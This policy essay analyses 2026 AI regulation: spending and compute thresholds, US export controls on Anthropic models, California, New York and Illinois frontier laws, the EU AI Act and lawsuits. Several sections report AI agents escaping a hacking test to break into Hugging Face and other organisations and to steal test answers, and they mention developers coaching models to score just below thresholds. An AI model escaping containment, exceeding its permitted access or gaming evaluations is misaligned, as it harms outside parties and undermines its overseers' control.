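Somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a main purpose of regulating AI now is to find out how dangerous the models are, and a developer that escapes regulation by finding nothing has a reason not to look. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Wang and colleagues stress that fine-tuning and different instructions can change a model's behaviour considerably after the developer has tested it.

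Measured abilities are more useful for setting a company's duties once the law covers it and requires it to test. A developer could still test half-heartedly, but it could no longer escape the law altogether by not testing.

### Uses

Wang and colleagues would generally regulate what people use AI for. The same model may write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, and these uses create different problems and call for different expertise. Rules about technical features can also push companies towards another technique that is no safer. When the European Union regulated crops altered by recombinant DNA technology, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops escaped those rules, although they may be at least as risky.

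A broad rule about how AI is used can cover far too much. A Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 would have required paperwork for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. By Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, it might have applied to a company that merely advertised a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. But a narrower rule that covered only final decisions would be easy to avoid, since an employer could have the AI rank the applicants and a manager approve the result.

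Rules about uses also don't cover dangers that arise before anyone uses the product, such as an AI model escaping during a test. And they fall mainly on adapters, and in Laufer and colleagues' model, rules of that kind backfire if they are too weak.

Wang and colleagues accept technical thresholds as a last resort, when rules about uses are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm. The risk that a model will help someone start an epidemic probably meets these conditions. They therefore disagree with supporters of frontier regulation mostly about more ordinary harms.

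### Company size and spending

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who differ over shielding developers from lawsuits, agree that frontier AI rules should apply to companies rather than to particular models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to revise this definition less often than one based on models.

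Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as companies. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug maker's later actions rarely make a drug it has already shipped riskier. Rules for the whole company can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee. Two models may be dangerous only in combination, such as a very capable agent and a weaker model that contains secret data about pathogens.

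This approach also avoids having to decide when a model is new. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a duty to report on each new one would lead to arguments about which changes count. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models.

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting $1.2 billion of spending equally among three subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few frontier developers the split would be obvious. Relabelling research as ordinary product development would be harder to detect. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest a threshold that counts only spending on computing, which would probably be easier to check. Revenue, which some laws use, would be a poor substitute because a company may train a dangerous model before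 it has sold anything.

The more serious error with a spending threshold is leaving out small companies. As AI development gets cheaper, a company may be able to build for $50 million what once cost $1 billion. A threshold can also cover a large company whose models are well behind the frontier, but that matters less because such a company can easily afford to write reports.

Exemptions give companies another way to avoid safety rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some of its duties. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, find that a developer may open its model just enough to qualify. They also find that whether a larger penalty or a stricter definition of openness has more effect depends on the model's initial capability. An exemption that rewards a developer for publishing a dangerous model's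 weights would be especially harmful, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Combining the definitions

No single definition covers the right companies in all of these hypothetical cases:

| Case | 10²⁶ operations | Dangerous ability | Regulated use | $1 billion in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer's largest model escapes during a test | Covered | Covered only if earlier tests found the danger | Not covered | Covered |
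| A small firm distils a model that can help make a pathogen | Usually not covered | Covered only if someone tests it | Not covered | Not covered |
| A start-up cheaply trains an ordinary chatbot with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A hospital supplier adapts a model to rank patients for treatment | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

A spending threshold for developers and rules on use for companies that adapt models would deal sensibly with every case except the small firm's pathogen model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer to that case. If many small firms could build such models, strict limits on owning or using them would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

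Rules for large developers could still help, because a firm that distils a model needs access to the original. A large developer that sells access through its own servers could watch for customers who collect answers in bulk and end their access. This would not work for models whose weights anyone can download.

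## How do current AI laws make do with the powers available?

Even a law that covers the right companies needs a power that fits the danger, and in 2026 governments mostly had to use powers designed for other purposes. The United States used export controls to take two AI models off the market. The European Union relied on a law that grew out of product safety, and campaigners in California sued under a consumer statute. Three American states passed laws specifically about frontier AI, but two of them gave the work to agencies that deal with earthquakes and banks.

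Each of these laws applies only after a specific event, such as an export, a sale or an injury. But the most worrying incidents of 2026 occurred during companies' own tests and injured nobody.

### Export controls as an off switch

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before wider release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created one anyway, because it invoked no statute that would support one.

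Ten days later the Commerce Department used an export control statute to restrict two models Anthropic had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals, and they let the department tell a single company that it needs a licence without writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use the models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day, probably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

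In late June the Commerce Department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both Mythos and Fable the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards in the meantime.

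Probably no other American power could have stopped the models so quickly. A lawsuit for damages requires an injury, and a new statute takes months. In the earlier example about the value of waiting, the ability to withdraw a harmful system after one period raised the value of releasing it early from 10 to 28. Export controls gave the government roughly that ability over models that run on a developer's own servers.

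However, the power is narrower than it looked in June. The letter restricted only foreign users, and it amounted to a full ban only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could keep selling to Americans, so a similar letter might have much less effect next time. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, it is also unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a prompt from abroad. No court ruled on the question in the 18 days the restriction lasted.

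Export controls also do little about models whose weights anyone can download. American export rules generally exclude published software, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) stresses that developers lose control once the weights are public. Requiring developers to get a licence before publishing weights would raise constitutional problems. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room for such a law. It is also unclear whether weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for that question to be settled.

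The most serious gap is in oversight of what happens inside the company. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. The government had been deciding who could use the model after its release, but the break-in started in OpenAI's test environment, where researchers had switched off some of the safeguards present in customers' copies.

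### What the government gave up for speed

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision on Anthropic and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most such decisions from public consultation and ordinary court review. Those exemptions, which make sense for stopping a shipment of missile parts, are harder to defend when officials are withdrawing a product that many Americans use.

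The letter to Anthropic also changed what "voluntary" meant for other developers. Suppose a developer thinks refusing an official request carries a 50% chance of an 18-day withdrawal like Anthropic's. It would then expect to lose nine days of sales by refusing, so it would rather accept any shorter delay. OpenAI agreed on 26 June to the government's request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, then waited about twelve days for permission to launch it widely.

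In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the liberal Center for American Progress, Adam Conner describes the result as a licensing system in all but name. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to one president holding this power in secret. The administration could, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to a new model and refuse the Democratic National Committee, and nobody outside would know. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since before the June letter, which makes it harder to trust the government's motives. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, also concludes that the order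 set up involuntary pre-approval.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, lists unanswered questions about the framework, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

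Part of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions in the classified hacking test could coach its model to score just below the threshold. But that doesn't justify hiding which companies the framework covers, how long a review may take or how to appeal. Rules make companies safer partly because companies can see in advance what to fix. Anthropic learned which safeguards would satisfy the Commerce Department only after losing its two best models for more than two weeks, and its rivals can't easily learn from the episode. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* warns that the uncertainty may also drive away foreign customers, who will hesitate to depend on models that Washington can suddenly shut off.

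The government can act quickly and still allow review. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the suspension takes effect at once, but the airline can appeal to a separate agency, which has 60 days to decide. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict AI models, with disclosure and court review. The theorem of second best suggests creating the new power and its safeguards together, because if Congress only added slow court hearings to export controls, the government might lose the one fast power it has.

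### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois wrote laws for frontier AI from scratch, and all three laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Any covered developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

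New York uses the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours for an incident report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's law the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit, so until 2028 the states will depend largely on what developers choose to tell them.

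A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a plan, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The laws probably work more through embarrassment, since a company that breaks a published promise gives evidence to journalists and to anyone who later sues it. But penalising broken promises without setting a minimum standard encourages companies to make weak ones. A developer that promises to "consider" outside testing is less likely to be fined than one that promises to do it every month.

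The states also had to use the agencies they had. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. New York set up its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. That department has experience examining large companies, so it may be better suited to the job, but both agencies will need to hire people who understand AI.

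In 2024 Colorado passed a much broader law, requiring companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it in 2026. A law written specifically for AI can be less stable than an existing law applied to AI, because everyone it affects still has a reason to fight it.

### A break-in that nobody may have had to report

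The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of the state laws' reporting rules. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Of the three laws, only California's was in force at the time, but all three define a critical safety incident the same way.

The definition has four parts, and three of them require actual harm. Under SB 53, for example, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless it leads to death or injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so these three parts did not apply.

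The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did get past their restrictions to steal the answers to a test, but they may have used every means they could find without hiding anything. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, so it probably was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The risk condition is the hardest to meet, because a break-in that cost little money is far less serious than mass injury.

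Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't tell whether these conditions hold until they have the report. They would require a report whenever a developer loses control of a model, even if no harm follows, and whenever a model shows surprising new abilities or security fails. The present laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena want reports detailed enough to guide officials' decisions, and they want agencies to have the power to investigate further. To limit the burden on developers, they would keep sensitive information confidential and let less urgent cases wait for a regular update.

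The omission matters because OpenAI's case was not the only one. Anthropic's Claude broke into three outside organisations during tests. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, adds that a Google Gemini model entered three companies' systems after guessing passwords it treated as part of the test. All three developers disclosed these cases themselves. A company that kept quiet might have broken no state reporting law, and would have avoided the investigations and lawsuits that the more open companies now face.

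### Product-safety law in Europe

European product law requires a manufacturer to say what a product is for, assess the risks of that use, and meet technical standards before selling it. This works well for lifts and toys. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, applied the same approach to AI with particular uses, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while legislators were still working on the draft. A model that can write poems, malware and legal advice has no single intended use, so legislators added a separate set of duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that could cause large-scale harm. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) observes that the act still treats AI as a product.

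The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in sales, that is up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. A lawyer quoted in The Next Web warns that a company can also be fined just for withholding information or blocking a test.

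The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the dangers that makers of the most advanced models must address. It also describes a panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The Next Web put the enforcement unit at 36 people, fewer than the US aviation regulator had overseeing Boeing's in-house inspectors before the 737 MAX crashes.

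Other parts of the act are late. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties now start in August 2028. The technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready, a typical problem for product law in fields where experts don't yet agree on good practice.

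### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. An AI agent can escape the developer's systems during this period and harm people outside the company. The exemption therefore suits AI agents less well than ordinary products such as toys, which hurt no customers if they break in the manufacturer's workshop.

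In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the break-ins, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

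Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can go further. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews's reporting on both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the act clearly leaves out testing and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official accepts that the act does not cover testing, but argues that it applies once a model gets out and affects the European market. The official's example was Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

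The text partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions," which seems to describe what happened. But the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to collect data, and nobody planned these escapes. The Commission has a better argument based on the duties themselves. Makers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covered all development, the reference to development in those duties would have little effect.

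That argument is easier to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, than about the unreleased model. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the break-in to a model intended only for internal research. Andrš argues that companies can't assume the act doesn't cover such a model. A model that helps build the next commercial product is arguably part of the business of selling that product, but no court has ruled on this.

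The same uncertainty affects reporting. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under European law, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Any penalty would also be harder to impose because the break-in happened in July, before the Commission's powers began in August.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December the Commission had not opened any and was still studying the companies' answers. The Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic within days of the release, while the Commission was still deciding whether to investigate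 more than four months after the break-in. European companies at least know which law the Commission is applying, and OpenAI and Anthropic can challenge its decisions in court.

### Asking a judge to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July break-in and alleges that OpenAI did not discover it until days later.

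The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Consumers normally use it against practices such as misleading pricing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the challenged practices include the development of superintelligence and the use of AI systems to improve themselves.

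One advantage of the statute over a suit for damages is that a judge can order a company to stop before anyone is hurt, so it does not matter whether the company could pay for a catastrophe. The statute's wording is also broad enough to cover practices the legislature never thought of.

But the groups will have to show that the practices have already cost them money or property, a condition that California voters added in 2004. The state's highest court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition by showing that it diverted staff and money to fight the practice. The groups will also have to persuade a judge to do a regulator's job. California courts sometimes decline such cases when the remedy would mean making complex policy or supervising an industry. Without technical staff, a judge who ordered a halt would need to define "new model," decide which safety research could continue,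 and work out when the danger had passed. An order would also bind only the companies in the case. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November, and a complete halt seems unlikely. A narrower order, for example to secure test environments, would suit a court much better.

Others are using different laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, has demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. Another nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, which punishes people who knowingly enter a system without permission. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Everyone accepts that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, but no person at OpenAI is known to have intended it.

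Competition law may even make safety harder. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit claiming that these companies conspired to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The suit came a week after several of the companies' leaders had publicly backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. It may fail, because publicly supporting a slowdown is not the same as agreeing to one. But an actual agreement would be legally risky, because in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings less safe.

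Restricting the output of a dangerous product can benefit outsiders, as with the monopolist that does harm, but that benefit doesn't count under a law that protects only competition. Congress could solve this by letting a safety agency approve specific agreements between developers. Requiring the agency's approval would also stop developers from using safety as an excuse to raise prices.

### Faults that a new law would share

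The July break-in shows which of these gaps come from borrowing:

| Law | What has to happen before it applies | Did it cover the July break-in? | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A foreign person gets access to a model | No | Borrowed form |
| California's SB 53 | Serious harm, or deception that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | Doubtful | Narrow drafting |
| EU AI Act | A company puts a model on the market | Disputed | Borrowed form |
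| California's consumer law | A business practice costs the plaintiff money or property | Undecided | Borrowed form |

A statute written for AI could apply from the start of training and cover a company's own use of its models, which would close the gaps in the first and third rows. It could also set public criteria and provide for a quick appeal. But such a statute may still leave gaps. SB 53 was written for AI, and it probably didn't cover the break-in either.

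*Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), by the law professor Margot Kaminski, identifies several weaknesses inherent in risk regulation. Such regulation is usually designed to make a technology safer on the assumption that society will use it, so regulators seldom consider whether to do without it. Risk regulation works better for harms that officials can quantify than for those they can't, such as a loss of dignity. It can also make political choices look technical, and it rarely compensates the people who get hurt.

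All of these apply to the laws of 2026. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they will manage catastrophic risk but lets them decide how much of it is acceptable. How dangerous a model the public should have is a political question, but the classified American test turns it into a score that the public can't see. If the Commission fines OpenAI, none of the money will go to compensate Hugging Face. Only the California suit raises the question of whether some of this technology should exist, and a trial court is a poor place to settle it. A new law could fairly easily provide compensation through a fund like the one for vaccine injuries. But choosing an acceptable level of risk would remain a political decision, so the best the law could do is make elected officials take that decision in public.

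The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that AI policy concentrated on immediate problems such as biased lending and neglected rare events that could hurt a whole society. Kolt wants regulators to prepare for such events before there is a record of them, as public health agencies are supposed to do for pandemics. Lawmakers have partly addressed this gap with SB 53 and the EU's duties for the most advanced models, which both target large-scale harm.

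No legal form makes the risk of an AI catastrophe easier to measure. If officials think the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, ten years without a catastrophe would barely help them tell which is right. Such a decade would occur about 90% of the time if the yearly chance is 1% and 99% of the time if it is 0.1%, so they should still put the probability of the higher figure at about 48%, down from 50%.

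Regulators can learn much more from near misses than from accidents, because near misses are more common. The narrow definition of a reportable incident is therefore one of the most damaging faults in the state laws, and one of the easiest to correct. A legislature could require a confidential report whenever a model gets out of a test environment, without first settling who is liable, what counts as deception or how likely a catastrophe is.

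## Does regulating at home help if rivals abroad are unregulated?

Even a well-drafted national law has little power over developers in other countries. A legislature has to treat the developers it can't regulate as a binding constraint, so the best rule for the whole world may be wrong for a single country. In the cement study by Fowlie and colleagues, for example, the best carbon tax was lower near the coasts, where untaxed imports arrive.

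### How many projects can leave

Suppose a country has 100 frontier AI projects, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, so it can expect two disasters. A safety rule would cut the risk to 1% per project, but a project that moves abroad to escape the rule carries a risk of 4%. If a share f of the projects moves, the expected number of disasters is

(1 − f) × 1 + f × 4 = 1 + 3f

The expected number of disasters worldwide is below 2 only if fewer than one third of the projects move abroad. It is 1.3 if 10 move and 2.5 if 50 move.

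The break-even point depends heavily on the risk abroad. If that risk were 2.5%, the rule would help as long as fewer than two thirds of the projects moved abroad. At 11%, the gain would disappear if just one project in ten moved.

The calculation also assumes that the total number of projects stays the same. If 40 developers reject the rule but half of them give up instead of moving abroad, the expected number of disasters is 1.4, compared with 2.2 if all 40 move. But foreign developers may start new projects to win customers from regulated developers. Twenty-five new foreign projects would cancel the rule's benefit even if nobody moved.

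### American companies that use Chinese models

Customers can switch to foreign AI even if no developer moves abroad. In November 2026, two Republican-chaired committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reported on the use of Chinese open-weight models by three American companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor). The committees concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance.

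These three cases are good evidence that customers switch easily, and they suggest that a rule making American models more expensive would push more customers towards Chinese ones. But the committees attribute the switching to price and quality, so the cases don't show that safety rules caused it. Three companies are also too few to show what share of the market has switched. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive."

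The cases provide even less evidence about risk. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb runs its adapted models on infrastructure in the United States. The committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. That is possible, but a lawmaker would still need an estimate of how much more harm a Chinese model does than an American one in the same job.

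The committees' more alarming example is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. That danger comes from publishing capable models. Criminals can download them whether or not Airbnb uses them to answer customers, so banning American companies from using them would do little to stop such attacks.

The committees also want the United States to build its own alternative. A cheap domestic model would give customers less reason to switch, but if its weights were public, nobody could recall it either.

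### A race to be first

Developers already abroad may also react to a home rule. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weak team can catch up by choosing a lower safety level. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

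A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to the team. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

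s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. The runner-up can win only by undercutting the leader's safety by more than Δ, and this is worth doing if the leader's safety is above Δ/e. The leader therefore stops at

s = Δ/e

With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

The model's formulas, which also cover teams that know only their own capability, give these chances of disaster:

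| Teams, enmity e and capability range μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. The last row, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, is a partial exception. There, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own capability, though teams that know nothing are still safest.

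How much safety a country can require depends mainly on how far ahead its developers are. If they have a large lead, it can demand a lot of safety without losing the race, but if they are barely ahead, it can't. However, the model behind this conclusion is very simple, because teams choose their level of safety only once and only the winner can cause a disaster.

### What later work changes

The economist Li Gan reaches a different conclusion about shared information in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, the labs would slow to the pace they would choose together, because nobody could get ahead. In the 2013 model, by contrast, teams learn how strong their rivals are but can't use their rivals' discoveries. Real labs publish late and keep some research private, so they would not slow down this much.

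Gan also cites Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the teams in their 2013 model choose only once, while firms in a continuing race can respond when a rival speeds up. Secrecy may therefore undermine an agreement to slow down, even if it calms a race that nobody is trying to stop.

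Gan's main scenario has three labs racing from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures that Gan borrows from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. A limit on research at all three labs would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The model's more useful result is that when one lab adopts the limit alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. A rule that binds American labs but not Chinese ones would presumably help more than one lab's restraint but less than a limit on everyone.

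Experiments on racing are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

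After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, but this pattern was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Patterns found this way are weak evidence, and the players risked only their own winnings. But if companies behave similarly, a domestic rule could make regulated developers more reckless in whatever it doesn't cover, because they would fear falling behind.

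### Would restraint hand over the lead?

Many American politicians and AI companies argue that if careful developers slow down, less careful ones will win. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without European-style regulation. In 2023 Dario Amodei told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. The argument has some force, because in a race with one winner, only the winner's safety matters.

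Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that giving up regulation to win makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty development destroys. Abiri doubts all three, and the evidence is clearest on the first. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and nearly twelve times as much private investment.

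Those figures are old, and a gap in test scores can't easily be converted into months. The House committees cite a newer comparison from September 2026, when an American developer reported that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees use this to argue that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, although a five-month gap is only slightly shorter.

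A short lead over rivals abroad weakens the case for deregulation, since the extra speed gains only a few months, but it also weakens the case for regulating alone. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a narrow lead can take few precautions without losing it. And if unregulated developers gain a dangerous ability five months later anyway, a domestic rule mostly postpones the danger from misuse. The rule can still prevent accidents at home, and defenders can use the extra months to repair vulnerable software.

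A modest rule might not use up the whole lead. Lifland expects Amodei's waiting period to cause a delay of about two months, and Gould and Bostock expect about four. A five-month lead would cover either delay, though it would barely cover the longer one.

Rivals might also slow down when the leader does. The House committees found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If that is right, an American slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. The finding also undermines the claim that American restraint would simply give China the lead, because catching up by imitation is easier than moving ahead.

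Racing can also weaken the safety research needed to make winning safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that competition draws human and AI labour away from safety, and that many safety methods work only if developers will hold back capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that fear of a rival could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI.

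Calling China unregulated is also misleading. According to Abiri, its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and filings with the government. Since these rules also enforce political orthodoxy, they are weak evidence that Chinese developers guard against epidemics or a loss of control. But anyone who puts the foreign risk at 4% should check what foreign developers do.

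### Extending the rule beyond the border

A country can make safety a condition of selling to its customers, wherever the developer is based. The EU's AI Act does this, and so would Hadfield's proposed register. Suppose half of the projects that leave in the example still want customers at home and therefore keep their risk at 1%. The average risk of a project that moves then falls from 4% to 2.5%, and the rule helps as long as fewer than two thirds of projects leave. But the condition does not affect a developer that does not need those customers, and it is hard to enforce against a company that quietly runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

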